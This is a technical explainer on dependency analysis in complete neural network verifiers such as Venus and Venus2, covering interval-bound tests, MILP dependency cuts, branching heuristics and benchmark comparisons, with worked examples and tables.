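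The test can miss more dependencies in later layers, because interval arithmetic treats the previous layer's outputs as independent. Suppose the second layer also had a neuron with pre-activation ReLU(d) − 0.1. It is active only if x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 1.1, which requires x1 ≥ 0.6 and makes e at least 0.4. So whenever this neuron is active, e is active too. But the test allows ReLU(c) to be anything from 0 to 1 when ReLU(d) is 0.1, so it computes a range of −0.2 to 0.8 for e and misses the dependency. Multi-neuron relaxations can retain some of the correlation between ReLU(c) and ReLU(d). *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) describes these relaxations as constraining groups of neurons jointly.

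### Bounding one neuron where another is zero

Botoeva and colleagues write that standard interval arithmetic can compute the bounds for Lemma 1, but they do not explain how to impose the condition that the other neuron is 0. The bounds can depend on how this is done. To bound c where d = 0, a verifier can solve d = 0 for x1 and substitute the result into c, which gives c = 1 − 0.5·x2 and a lower bound of 0.5. If it solves for x2 instead, it gets x2 = 2 − 2·x1, but c does not contain x2, so the interval for c remains −1 to 1.

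*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) solves a closely related problem exactly. To tighten bounds after a split, it minimises a linear function over a box of inputs subject to one linear inequality. This problem is equivalent to the continuous knapsack problem, which a greedy algorithm solves.

For example, to find the smallest value of c when d ≥ 0, the algorithm starts with x1 = −1, where c is smallest. Raising x2 increases d without changing c, so the algorithm sets x2 to its maximum of 1. Then d is −1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5. To bring d up to 0, x1 must rise by 1.5, so the minimum of c is 0.5. With more inputs, the algorithm first adjusts those that increase the objective least per unit of progress on the constraint. Sorting n inputs takes time proportional to n·log n.

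This calculation proves that c is active whenever d is, without a second bound on d where c = 0. Checking for all four kinds of dependency takes four bounds with either approach. Lemma 1 uses an upper and a lower bound on each axis, while the inequality version uses an upper and a lower bound on q for each phase of p.

### Neurons in consecutive layers

A neuron in the next layer is not a linear function of the inputs, so the convexity argument does not apply. The test for consecutive layers instead sets the output of a neuron in the earlier layer to 0 and checks whether the bounds of a neuron in the next layer still lie on both sides of zero.

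Let w be the weight from p to q. Since p is unstable, its output lies between 0 and its upper bound u_p. If w is positive, interval arithmetic adds w·u_p to the upper bound u_q and nothing to the lower bound l_q. If p is inactive, its output is 0, so the upper bound on q falls to u_q − w·u_p. If w is negative, p contributes only to the lower bound, which rises to l_q − w·u_p when p is inactive. Lemma 3 gives two conditions:

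- If u_q − w·u_p ≤ 0, then p inactive implies q inactive.
- If l_q − w·u_p ≥ 0, then p inactive implies q active.

A verifier does not have to check the sign of w first. If w is negative, u_q − w·u_p is larger than u_q and therefore positive, so the first condition correctly fails. The second condition fails in the same way if w is positive.

For c and e, the weight is 1, the upper bound on e is 0.8 and the upper bound on c is 1. The result is 0.8 − 1·1 = −0.2, so c inactive implies e inactive. The example network has four pairs to test:

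| Pair | Weight | u_q − w·u_p | l_q − w·u_p | Dependency found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and e | 1 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 | c inactive implies e inactive |
| c and f | −1 | 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 | −3 + 1 = −2 | None |
| d and e | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | None |
| d and f | 1 | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 | −3 − 0.5 = −3.5 | None |

The second condition holds in an example from the paper where an inactive neuron p forces the next neuron, q, to be active. The lower bound on q is −1, the weight is −1 and the output of p is at most 1, so when p is inactive the lower bound rises to −1 + 1 = 0. Unlike Lemma 1, Lemma 3 allows a bound of exactly 0, so a verifier that uses contrapositives has to handle that case carefully.

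The same-layer test finds no dependency between e and f. Where e = 0, ReLU(c) is 0.2 and f can be anything from 1 − 0.2 + 0 − 3 = −2.2 to 5 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 3 = 2.3. The tests find two other dependencies, which leave 10 of the 16 configurations, although only seven occur on the square.

### The cost of testing all pairs

Botoeva and colleagues put the running time at O(k·s²) for k layers of at most s neurons. The number of neuron pairs grows at the same rate. If all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, its six layers of 50 would contain 7,350 pairs within layers and 12,500 between consecutive layers.

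The consecutive-layer test takes one multiplication and one subtraction per pair, so the estimate fits it well. The same-layer test takes more work, because bounding p where q = 0 involves all the incoming values, and there can be s or more of them. Going through them for every pair takes about k·s³ steps, and the exact greedy method adds a factor of log s for sorting. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, who reuse the tests, assume s² steps per test, or k·s⁴ in total, though elsewhere they call the procedure quadratic. All these estimates are polynomial, while the number of configurations is exponential.

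### Active neurons that force later ones

Lemma 3 also states that no dependency from one layer to the next starts from an active phase. This is correct for interval arithmetic. An unstable neuron's output ranges from 0 to u_p, and assuming that the neuron is active does not narrow this range, because its pre-activation can still be anything from 0 to u_p, so the bounds in the next layer stay the same.

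However, the statement is false for the network itself. In the example network, e is active whenever d is, even though the weight from d to e is 0. The dependency arises because both neurons depend on x1, and interval arithmetic discards that information.

Botoeva and colleagues define a neuron's state by its computed bounds, so the claim is correct if those are plain interval bounds. The claim is wrong under Kouvaros and Lomuscio's definition, which concerns the inputs themselves, because "d active implies e active" is a dependency under that definition.

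The claim can also fail for bounds that keep linear expressions in the inputs. Suppose the second layer had a neuron g = ReLU(c) − ReLU(a) + 1.5. If c is active, ReLU(c) is exactly x1, so

g = x1 − (x1 + x2 + 3) + 1.5 = −x2 − 1.5

This is at most −0.5, so c active implies g inactive. Neuron g is unstable over the whole square, since it is 0.5 at (−1, −1). Plain interval arithmetic bounds g between −3.5 and 1.5 whether or not the verifier assumes c is active, but the linear expression shows the dependency because x1 cancels. Botoeva and colleagues' verifier, Venus, computes bounds with such expressions, but its test for consecutive layers checks only the inactive phase of the earlier neuron.

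### Dependencies that skip a layer

According to Lemma 2, any configuration that satisfies all the dependencies between consecutive layers also satisfies those between layers further apart. Botoeva and colleagues state the lemma without proof and conclude that consecutive-layer dependencies are enough to reach the smallest possible set of configurations.

The idea is plausible, since the neurons in one layer can affect those two layers later only through the layer between them. But a phase can narrow the range of an intermediate neuron without fixing its phase, and the narrower range may be enough to fix a later one. This happens in a separate network with x1 in [−1, 2] and x2 in [−1, 1]:

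- p = x1
- r = x2 + 1
- q = ReLU(p) + 0.4·ReLU(r) − 0.4
- t = ReLU(q) − 1

The pre-activation value of neuron r lies between 0 and 2, so r is always active. The bounds are −1 to 2 for p, −0.4 to 2.4 for q and −1 to 1.4 for t, so all three are unstable.

If p is inactive, then q = 0.4·(x2 + 1) − 0.4 = 0.4·x2, which ranges from −0.4 to 0.4. The phase of q is still undecided, but t is at most 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so t is inactive whenever p is inactive.

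This conclusion does not follow from any chain of dependencies between consecutive layers. The test for p and q gives 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 and −0.4 − 2 = −2.4, so it finds no dependency. None exists, because all four combinations of their phases occur. The test for q and t gives 1.4 − 2.4 = −1, so q inactive implies t inactive. This is the only dependency between consecutive layers, since t can take either phase when q is active.

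The configuration with p inactive and both q and t active satisfies this dependency, so it passes every consecutive-layer test. Yet no input produces it. Of the eight configurations, the dependency between q and t rules out two, which leaves six. The remaining five all occur:

| Input (x1, x2) | q | t | Phases of p, q, t |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −0.4 | −1 | Inactive, inactive, inactive |
| (−1, 1) | 0.4 | −0.6 | Inactive, active, inactive |
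| (0.1, −1) | −0.3 | −1 | Active, inactive, inactive |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | Active, active, inactive |
| (2, 1) | 2.4 | 1.4 | Active, active, active |

Venus remains sound despite the counterexample, because a missing dependency can only leave extra configurations to search. If the verifier branches on p and recomputes the bounds, it recovers this deduction, because setting ReLU(p) to 0 lowers the upper bound on q to 0.4 and the upper bound on t to −0.6.

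However, the verifier does not have the dependency before it branches, and it may miss the contrapositive if it branches on t first. Assuming that t is active changes no bounds in earlier layers unless the verifier also propagates backwards. If it does, t ≥ 0 requires ReLU(q) ≥ 1, which requires ReLU(p) ≥ 1 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.6, so p is active.

### Probing for dependencies in any layer

Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, replace the pairwise tests with probes of both phases of every unstable neuron. If a probe does not refute the assumed phase, the method records an implication from that phase to each neuron phase fixed by the new bounds, in any layer. In the network above, assuming that p is inactive would immediately reveal "p inactive implies t inactive".

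The proof that these implications are correct assumes only that the bounds are valid. If the bounds on t computed with p inactive are entirely below zero, no input can make p inactive and t active. Davis and Wu also deduce phases in α,β-CROWN, something Davis and colleagues had ruled out, and they prove that combining the bounds from both phases of a neuron gives valid bounds.

Davis and Wu describe the implications as facts about the network on an input region, independent of the query, but their proof covers only inputs that satisfy the query. If the output condition helped tighten the bounds, an implication may not hold for a different query.

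Probing takes more computation than the pairwise tests. An interval pass uses each weight once, which takes about k·s² steps, and up to k·s neurons each need two passes. Davis and Wu use tighter bounds than intervals but limit the work on each probe. In Marabou, a probe is one pass of DeepPoly, which carries linear expressions through the network, followed by a feasibility check of at most 400 simplex steps. In α,β-CROWN, a probe is a single bounding pass that reuses settings the verifier has already optimised.

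The time spent on probing varies widely. On ACAS Xu, probing took a median of 3.83 seconds per query and 2.6% of Marabou's total running time. On handwritten-digit classifiers, it took 19.2% of the total time. The median there was 38 seconds per query, but a few slow queries raised the mean to 135 seconds. In α,β-CROWN, probing took between 0.2% and 6% of the running time on image classifiers.

### How tighter bounds reveal more dependencies

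Botoeva and colleagues point out that their tests depend on the computed bounds, so splitting the input region or using tighter bounds can reveal more dependencies. For example, whether a verifier can find "d active implies f active" depends on how it uses the condition d ≥ 0.

When c and d are both undecided, a verifier can replace their ReLUs with linear bounds. On [−1, 1], ReLU(c) is at most (x1 + 1)/2, and ReLU(d) is at least 0. Since a is always active,

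f ≥ (x1 + x2 + 3) − (x1 + 1)/2 + 0 − 3 = 0.5·x1 + x2 − 0.5

Over the whole square, this gives f ≥ −2. Zhou and colleagues have two ways to tighten such a bound after a split. One, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest box containing every point with d ≥ 0, which here means x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0. The lower bound on f becomes 0.25 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.25, which is still slightly below zero, so it doesn't fix the phase of f.

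"Complete clipping" minimises the same expression subject to d ≥ 0 itself. This excludes the point x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0, which is in the smaller box but has d = −0.5. The minimum is now 0, at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. So f ≥ 0 whenever d is active, which establishes the dependency.

With a single constraint, the greedy method computes this minimum exactly. With several, Zhou and colleagues give each constraint a multiplier and adjust the multipliers in turn, using a procedure that runs in parallel on a graphics processor. In their comparison, a round took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi, limited to ten simplex iterations, took 2.47 seconds and was similarly accurate.

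The choice of linear bound can also determine whether the verifier finds a dependency. To find "d active implies e active", it needs a lower bound on ReLU(c), and both 0 and c are valid. Using c gives e ≥ x1 − 0.2, which is at least 0.3 when d is active, but using 0 gives only e ≥ −0.2, so the verifier misses the dependency however precisely it handles d ≥ 0.

### How fixed phases reveal more dependencies

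Setting one neuron's output to 0 may not fix a later neuron if another can still activate it. Suppose the second layer of the example network had a neuron h = ReLU(c) + 2·ReLU(d) − 0.5, whose upper bound is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. In the consecutive-layer test, this bound falls to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 when c is inactive and to 1.5 − 2·0.5 = 0.5 when d is inactive. Both bounds are positive, so neither neuron's inactivity appears to force h to be inactive.

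Once d is fixed as inactive, the upper bound on h falls to 0.5. The test for c then gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which shows that c inactive implies h inactive. This dependency holds on the whole square, because c inactive also implies d inactive. The test did not detect it at first because it sets only one output to 0 and does not also apply the dependency between c and d.

Botoeva and colleagues argue that dependencies are rarer before the search, when most neurons are still undecided. Venus therefore repeats its analysis during the search, when the solver has fixed some phases. Their pseudocode sets the outputs of neurons assumed inactive to 0 and recomputes the remaining bounds. It makes no change for neurons assumed active, for the same reason that Lemma 3 has no condition for them. Any new dependencies hold only under the phases the solver has assumed so far.

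Davis and Wu repeat their probes only when no split is active, so that the new implications hold for the whole query. They also wait until the verifier has fixed at least one more phase since the last round, because otherwise the same probes would give the same results. Each new round takes about as long as the first.

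## Using dependencies to add constraints and to choose where to branch

The verifier Venus (Botoeva et al., 2020) turns the dependencies it finds during the search into constraints that apply only below the search-tree node where it found them. Its successor, Venus2 (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021), uses dependencies mainly to choose which neuron to branch on.

### Turning a dependency into a constraint

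Venus encodes the query as a MILP and leaves the branching to Gurobi. At some nodes of the search tree, Venus uses a callback, which lets outside code add constraints while the solver is running. Venus checks which δ variables Gurobi has fixed, recomputes the bounds, tests for dependencies, and adds each one it finds as a linear inequality called a dependency cut.

At the root, where Gurobi has not fixed anything yet, the cuts are short. In the example network, "c inactive implies d inactive" becomes

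δ_d ≤ δ_c

If δ_c is 0, δ_d must be 0 as well. If δ_c is 1, δ_d can take either value.

The cut can help even before Gurobi branches, while the δ variables can still be fractions. At the input (−1, 1), c is −1 and the big-M inequalities allow only δ_c = 0. Neuron d is −1.5 there, so its true output is 0, but the inequalities still allow δ_d = 1/3 and an output of about 0.17. The cut forces δ_d and the output to 0. The other dependency from Venus's tests, δ_e ≤ δ_c, does not tighten the linear program in this way because the inequalities for c and e already limit the output of e to 0.8·δ_c.

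### Theorem 1

Suppose again that the second layer has an extra neuron h = ReLU(c) + 2·ReLU(d) − 0.5. The test for consecutive layers finds "c inactive implies h inactive" only once d is inactive. If Gurobi reaches a node where δ_d = 0, Venus can add the cut

δ_h ≤ δ_c + δ_d

Below that node, δ_d is 0, so the cut reduces to δ_h ≤ δ_c, which is the dependency. In the part of the tree where d is active, the right side is at least 1, so the cut has no effect.

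In general, the right side has one extra term for every phase Gurobi has assumed. The term is δ for a neuron assumed inactive and 1 − δ for one assumed active, so it is 0 if the phase holds and 1 if it does not. If Gurobi had also assumed that f is active, the cut would be δ_h ≤ δ_c + δ_d + (1 − δ_f). The terms for the two neurons in the dependency are chosen the same way, so "p active implies q active" gives 1 − δ_q ≤ 1 − δ_p plus the extra terms.

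Theorem 1 states that these cuts do what they should:

- A configuration that matches all the assumed phases satisfies the cut exactly when it satisfies the dependency.
- A configuration that differs from any assumed phase satisfies the cut automatically.

If every assumed phase holds, the extra terms add up to 0 and only the dependency remains. If any phase fails, they add up to at least 1, and the constraint holds automatically because its left side can never exceed 1.

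The theorem applies to configurations, in which each δ is 0 or 1. When the δ values are fractional, the cut can have an effect elsewhere in the tree. For example, if δ_c is 0.2 and δ_d is 0.3, the cut limits δ_h to 0.5. This is harmless because every δ is 0 or 1 in a genuine counterexample.

Cuts from deeper nodes rule out fewer configurations. With n undecided neurons at the root, a dependency found there removes 2^(n−2) configurations, but one found after Gurobi has assumed k phases removes only 2^(n−k−2). The example with h has five undecided neurons, so δ_h ≤ δ_c + δ_d removes 4 of the 32 configurations, while δ_h ≤ δ_c would remove 8. Venus's test cannot justify the stronger cut at the root, but Gurobi can get the same result from the two cuts it has. When δ_c = 0, one cut forces δ_d = 0, and δ_h ≤ δ_c + δ_d then forces δ_h = 0.

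### Why Venus rarely runs the analysis

Running the dependency analysis takes time, and each cut makes the solver's linear programs larger, so Venus runs the analysis and adds cuts in only a small fraction of callbacks. Botoeva and colleagues varied this fraction on 100 MNIST images and found that Venus was fastest when the fraction was between 0.00014 and 0.00025, or about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 callbacks.

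### Splitting the input region first

Before calling Gurobi, Venus can also split the query by halving the input region along one input at a time. It chooses the input for which the two halves have the largest average share of stable neurons.

On the example square, interval arithmetic proves two of the six neurons stable. Halving the range of x1 gives five stable neurons in the lower half and three in the upper half, an average of 4 out of 6. Halving the range of x2 gives three and two, an average of 2.5 out of 6. Venus would therefore split on x1.

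The method keeps splitting as long as the halves have a better average score than the region they came from. The score rises with the increase in the share of stable neurons and falls with depth. This works well when there are few inputs, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and halving the range of one pixel changes very little.

### The MNIST ablation

Botoeva and colleagues measured the contribution of each technique by running Venus with different combinations of techniques on 100 MNIST queries. The network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons. For each query, Venus had up to one hour to determine whether changing every pixel by up to 0.05 could alter the classification.

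The "ideal" encoding, an alternative to big-M, describes each ReLU as tightly as linear inequalities for a single neuron can. Venus adds these inequalities as cuts during the search.

| Version | Queries solved | Average time (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain big-M | 98 | 38.15 | 13,555 |
| Input splitting | 98 | 42.58 | 11,410 |
| Ideal encoding | 100 | 36.02 | 6,778 |
| Splitting and ideal encoding | 100 | 36.75 | 8,278 |
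| Inter-layer dependencies | 99 | 30.06 | 8,561 |
| Intra-layer dependencies | 98 | 33.03 | 10,427 |
| Both kinds of dependency | 98 | 25.81 | 9,729 |
| Everything | 100 | 26.52 | 5,953 |

The averages cover only the queries that every version solved, of which there were 97, judging by the totals. Inter-layer dependencies reduced the average time on these queries by 21%, intra-layer dependencies by 13%, and both together by 32%. The two kinds therefore seem to help in largely separate ways. The ideal encoding reduced the average time by only 6%.

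The ranking changes when the hardest queries are included. The ideal encoding solved all 100 queries, while both kinds of dependency together solved 98, the same as plain big-M. Two one-hour timeouts would account for 7,200 of the 9,729 seconds taken with both kinds of dependency. So dependency cuts mostly made solvable queries faster, while the ideal encoding helped more with the few that were close to the time limit. A difference of one or two queries is weak evidence, though, and inter-layer dependencies alone solved 99, one more than both kinds together.

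With every technique switched on, the total time was lower than with dependencies or the ideal encoding alone, but the average was 26.52 seconds, slightly higher than the 25.81 seconds with dependencies alone. Botoeva and colleagues nevertheless conclude that combining the two beats either one on every measure. The full version also includes input splitting, which did not improve the average on these images, so the table does not show how dependencies and the ideal encoding would perform together without it.

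The ablation covers one network and one radius, but that radius was a hard one. When Botoeva and colleagues varied the radius from 0.01 to 0.2, Venus was slowest between 0.05 and 0.07. Smaller radii give tighter bounds, and larger ones make counterexamples easier to find.

### Venus against other verifiers

NSVerify, an earlier MILP-based verifier, solved 95 of the same MNIST queries in 26,907 seconds, about 4.5 times Venus's total time. Dependencies explain only part of this gap, because even the plain big-M version of Venus took about half as long as NSVerify. Other differences between the programs, perhaps tighter bounds, must matter a great deal.

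Venus's lead over NSVerify was larger on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Both tools solved all 100 queries, Venus in 857 seconds and NSVerify in 6,898. Botoeva and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on this dataset, so it is unknown how much of that lead was due to dependencies.

Venus also solved 170 of 172 ACAS Xu queries, more than any of its three competitors. But Botoeva and colleagues switched the dependency analysis off for these runs, so the result doesn't show whether dependencies help. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which suits input splitting.

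### Branching on the neuron with the most dependents

With cuts, Gurobi still decides where to branch and what to make of the extra constraints. Venus2 takes over the first levels of branching itself, so that it can remove δ variables from the MILP before Gurobi sees it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the dependencies and arrange them in an implication graph.
2. For each neuron, count the phases that follow from it being active and those that follow from it being inactive, including through chains. The sum is the neuron's dependency degree.
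3. Branch on the neuron with the highest degree. In each branch, fix that neuron and everything that follows from its phase.
4. Discard a branch if the implications would make some neuron both active and inactive.
5. Repeat this to a chosen depth, then encode each remaining subproblem as a MILP. Gurobi can solve these in parallel.

The table shows the degrees for the example network (without h), assuming the verifier has all four of the network's dependencies. The last column gives the total number of configurations left in the two branches if the verifier makes no further use of the dependencies.

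| Neuron | Fixed if it is active | Fixed if it is inactive | Degree | δ variables left | Configurations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | None | d, e | 2 | 3 and 1 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| d | c, e, f | None | 3 | 0 and 3 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| e | c | d | 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| f | None | d | 1 | 3 and 2 | 8 + 4 = 12 |

Venus2 would branch on d. If d is active, the other three neurons are also active, so the subproblem is a linear program. If d is inactive, no other neuron's state is determined, and three δ variables remain.

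Kouvaros and Lomuscio say that branching on the neuron with the highest degree leaves the fewest binary variables, which is true of the total over both branches (three for d and four for e). But the number of configurations is exponential in the number of variables, so the balance between the branches also matters, and e leaves fewer configurations than d. The lookahead score of Davis and colleagues multiplies the two counts instead of adding them. In this table, e scores 1/3 and every other neuron scores 0.

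The choice also depends on which dependencies the verifier can detect. Venus's pairwise tests detect only the two dependencies that start from c being inactive. With those and their contrapositives, c has degree 2, d and e have degree 1, and f has degree 0, so the verifier would branch on c.

### Iterative branching and the branch monitor

Since each split may create new dependencies, the most accurate method would build a new graph every time. This takes a lot of computation in a large network because all the pairs must be tested again. With iterative branching, Venus2 uses the same graph for several splits. Once none of the undecided neurons has any dependents left in the graph, it recomputes the bounds and builds a new one. Because the graph can be out of date between rebuilds, the neuron Venus2 chooses may not have the highest degree at that point.

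Venus2 uses a branch monitor to avoid this work on easy queries. Gurobi first tries the original MILP, and dependency-based branching starts only if the search passes a set number of nodes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio set this threshold to 500 nodes for ACAS Xu and the six-layer MNIST network, 5,000 for the four-layer network and 10,000 for the two-layer one. They chose higher thresholds for networks where Gurobi processes nodes faster.

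Venus2 did best with intermediate thresholds, since low ones cause unnecessary branching and high ones delay branching on queries that need it. Intermediate branching depths also worked best, because a shallow tree makes little use of the dependencies and a deep one has to branch on neurons with few dependents.

### Results for Venus2

Kouvaros and Lomuscio compared Venus2 with seven other verifiers on 186 ACAS Xu queries and 150 MNIST queries, with a limit of 30 minutes per query. The MNIST networks had two, four or six layers of 256 ReLUs. The closest competitor overall was nnenum, which computes the set of values that each layer can produce.

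| Benchmark | Queries | Venus2 | nnenum | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 (11.3 s) | 186 (1.8 s) | 184 (123.3 s) |
| Two layers, radius 0.02 | 25 | 25 (0.3 s) | 25 (1.7 s) | 25 (0.6 s) |
| Two layers, radius 0.05 | 25 | 25 (2.8 s) | 25 (19.1 s) | 25 (5.5 s) |
| Four layers, radius 0.02 | 25 | 25 (4.3 s) | 24 (96.5 s) | 24 (83.6 s) |
| Four layers, radius 0.05 | 25 | 25 (383.1 s) | 6 (1,267.8 s) | 3 (1,603.1 s) |
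| Six layers, radius 0.02 | 25 | 25 (120.9 s) | 21 (293.0 s) | 9 (1,112.2 s) |
| Six layers, radius 0.05 | 25 | 25 (605.7 s) | 6 (1,270.9 s) | 3 (1,595.0 s) |

Venus2 solved all 336 queries in an average of 96.6 seconds, while nnenum solved 293 and averaged 237.0 seconds. The 145% gain that the paper highlights comes from these averages, since nnenum took about 2.45 times as long. Averages calculated from the individual rows are about 89 and 220 seconds, but the ratio is nearly the same.

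Almost all of Venus2's advantage comes from the hard MNIST queries. On ACAS Xu, nnenum was about six times faster than Venus2. Both nnenum and another verifier, VeriNet, solved more MNIST queries than Venus2 within 100 seconds. Kouvaros and Lomuscio attribute this to the time Venus2 spends building graphs and MILPs. On the four-layer network at radius 0.05, the verifier ERAN was a stronger rival than nnenum, solving 22 queries to nnenum's six.

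### What the choice of neuron contributes

Venus2 differs from the other tools in many design choices, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one choice. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also changed one part of Venus2 at a time and reran the MNIST queries with radius 0.05. Each table cell gives the number of queries solved out of 25 and the average time.

| Version | Two layers | Four layers | Six layers |
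|---|---|---|---|
| Full Venus2 | 25 (2.8 s) | 25 (383 s) | 25 (606 s) |
| Random choice of neuron | 25 (4.3 s) | 23 (712 s) | 18 (1,105 s) |
| Iterative branching off | 25 (6.6 s) | 24 (472 s) | 17 (1,097 s) |
| One thread | 25 (6.0 s) | 24 (501 s) | 21 (1,154 s) |

The comparison with the random version is the most direct test of the idea. On the six-layer network, choosing neurons by dependency degree solved seven more queries than choosing them at random and cut the average time by 45%. The effect was small on the two-layer network, where the monitor apparently started dependency-based branching on only two of the 25 queries.

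But random branching still solved 18 queries on the six-layer network, while the original Venus solved three. So at least 15 of the 22 extra queries that Venus2 solved did not require choosing neurons by degree. Those gains may be due more to splitting the query before calling Gurobi, or to other differences between the two programs. Running the subproblems in parallel is not the main reason, since Venus2 solved 21 queries on a single thread.

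The paper does not say whether the random version still fixed the dependents of the neuron it chose. If it did, the test measures only the effect of how the neuron is chosen, not the benefit of fixing its dependents. Random choice is also a weak baseline. A more informative one would have been a rule, run in the same program, that picks the neuron whose split most improves the bounds.

On the six-layer network, turning off iterative branching hurt performance about as much as choosing neurons at random. That version always had an up-to-date graph, so it could pick the neuron with the highest current degree, but it solved only 17 queries. The time spent rebuilding the graph apparently cancelled out the benefit of better choices.

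### An independent test in 2021

Venus2 also entered the field's 2021 competition, where the organisers ran all the tools. Its team describes this version as using both dependency cuts and dependency-based branching. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) report in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that it finished seventh overall. But it entered only three benchmarks, and the ranking favoured tools that entered more.

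One of those benchmarks used MNIST networks of the same sizes as those in the Venus2 paper, with 90 queries at radii of 0.03 and 0.05. The time limit was two minutes for the two-layer network and five minutes for the others. Venus2 and nnenum each solved 47 queries, VeriNet solved 60, and α,β-CROWN, which ran on a graphics processor, solved 70. On ACAS Xu, Venus2 solved 184 of 186 queries and nnenum solved 185.

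Venus2 therefore lost its lead over nnenum on MNIST in the contest. The images, radii and machines differed from those in the paper, but the shorter time limits probably explain much of the change. In the paper, Venus2 needed an average of ten minutes for the six-layer network at radius 0.05, twice the contest's limit.

### Later use of Venus and its ideas

In 2021, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied Venus to two neural network systems developed by Boeing, to find the conditions under which they operate safely or to produce counterexamples. Venus is not listed as an entrant in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) or *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023).

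*Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) uses Venus to test a faster way of computing bounds. Back-substitution expresses a neuron's pre-activation in terms of the previous layer, then continues layer by layer back to the input. This gives tight bounds but takes a lot of computation. At intermediate layers, the new method uses bounds it has already computed to check whether the neuron is stable. If so, it skips the remaining steps, because a tighter bound would make no difference.

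The check takes time, so the method runs it only where the predicted time saved exceeds the time spent. On ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, the method shortened Venus's total running time by about a quarter at the smallest radius. At the largest radius, all 50 queries timed out with or without it. These experiments varied only the bound computation, so they are not a new test of dependency-based branching.

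No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have run that test. Ladner and colleagues reproduce descriptions of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest, and none of the descriptions mentions dependency analysis. Current branching rules tend to be designed to tighten bounds instead. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), for example, describes the goal as choosing the neuron that most reduces the error of the linear approximation.

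One likely reason for the change is that verifiers such as α,β-CROWN recompute bounds for many branches at once on a GPU, and the new bounds can fix a neuron's dependents without a separate search for dependencies. The lookahead method of Davis and colleagues again counts how many neurons a split would fix.

Botoeva, the Venus paper's first author, now works on another verifier, Bright, which came seventh in the 2026 contest. Bright runs branch-and-bound on a graphics processor and lets researchers use their own branching rules or pass parts of the search to a MILP solver.

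## Implications among several neurons, learned from failed branches

Dependencies do not capture any implication that needs more than one assumption. For example, the neurons p, q and r with pre-activations x1, x2 and x1 + x2 have no dependencies, but if p and q are both active, r must be active too. A verifier can store this as the clause "p inactive or q inactive or r active". Similarly, if p and q are both inactive, r must be inactive, which gives the clause "p active or q active or r inactive". Each clause rules out one of the eight configurations, and the other six all occur on the square.

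### From one phase to many

Probing, dependencies and longer clauses all come from the same argument. The verifier assumes k phases and proves that no counterexample has all of them, which gives a conflict clause with k literals. Once k − 1 of the assumed phases hold, the remaining neuron must take the opposite of its assumed phase.

| Phases refuted together | Result | When it fixes a phase | Share of configurations removed |
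|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed phase | Immediately | 1/2 |
| 2 | A dependency | When one of the phases holds | 1/4 |
| 3 | A three-part clause | When two of the phases hold | 1/8 |
| k | A k-part clause | When k − 1 of the phases hold | 1/2^k |

A clause can fix the state of any neuron in it, depending on the states of the others. If p is active and r is inactive, for example, the clause for p, q and r makes q inactive.

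Every failed branch in branch-and-bound rules out a combination of phases, which gives a conflict clause. But a branch that fails after 20 splits gives a clause with 20 literals. That clause excludes only about one in a million configurations, and it can't fix a neuron's phase until the other 19 phases match the failed branch.

Such a clause is also useless in the rest of the same search tree, because every other branch differs from the failed one in at least one assumed phase and so already satisfies the clause. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* and give two remedies, shortening the clause or using it in a different tree.

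A shorter clause can rule out a combination of neuron states in more of the search tree. For example, let r have pre-activation x1 + x2 + 0.5, which is positive whenever p and q are active, and let m have a third input, x3, as its pre-activation. Suppose the verifier splits on m first, and a branch fails after assuming that m, p and q are active and r is inactive. The full clause includes "m inactive", so it has no effect in the half of the tree where m is inactive, and the verifier may have to refute the same combination of p, q and r again there. Removing "m inactive" lets the clause rule out the combination in both halves.

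### Elastic filtering in Planet

Planet solves a linear program to check each set of phases. When the program has no solution, Ehlers uses a method called elastic filtering to find out which phases are responsible. Each neuron gets a slack variable, which measures how far the solution may violate the constraints for that neuron's phase. The solver then minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. In the example, with equal weights, it could proceed as follows:

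1. The smallest total slack is 0.5. Suppose the solver assigns all of it to r, which may then be as large as 0.5. Planet sets this slack to 0, so r must be inactive.
2. The solver now needs a slack of 0.5 for p or q. Suppose it chooses q, with x2 = −0.5. Planet sets this slack to 0 as well.
3. The solver needs a slack of 0.5 for p, and Planet sets that to 0.
4. The program no longer has a solution, so the phases of r, q and p are enough for a contradiction.

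The slack of m was 0 throughout, so m does not appear in the clause. The method does not check whether an even smaller set would suffice, and it solves several linear programs for each failed branch.

Planet can also learn a clause when the linear program has a solution. Planet then minimises the total output of the undecided ReLUs (max-pooling neurons need an extra condition). If the minimum is above 0, at least one of these ReLUs must be active under the phases assumed so far. For the running example and the query y ≥ 3, ReLU(e) and ReLU(f) must add up to at least 3. The learned clause is "c, d, e or f is active", which removes only one of the 16 configurations.

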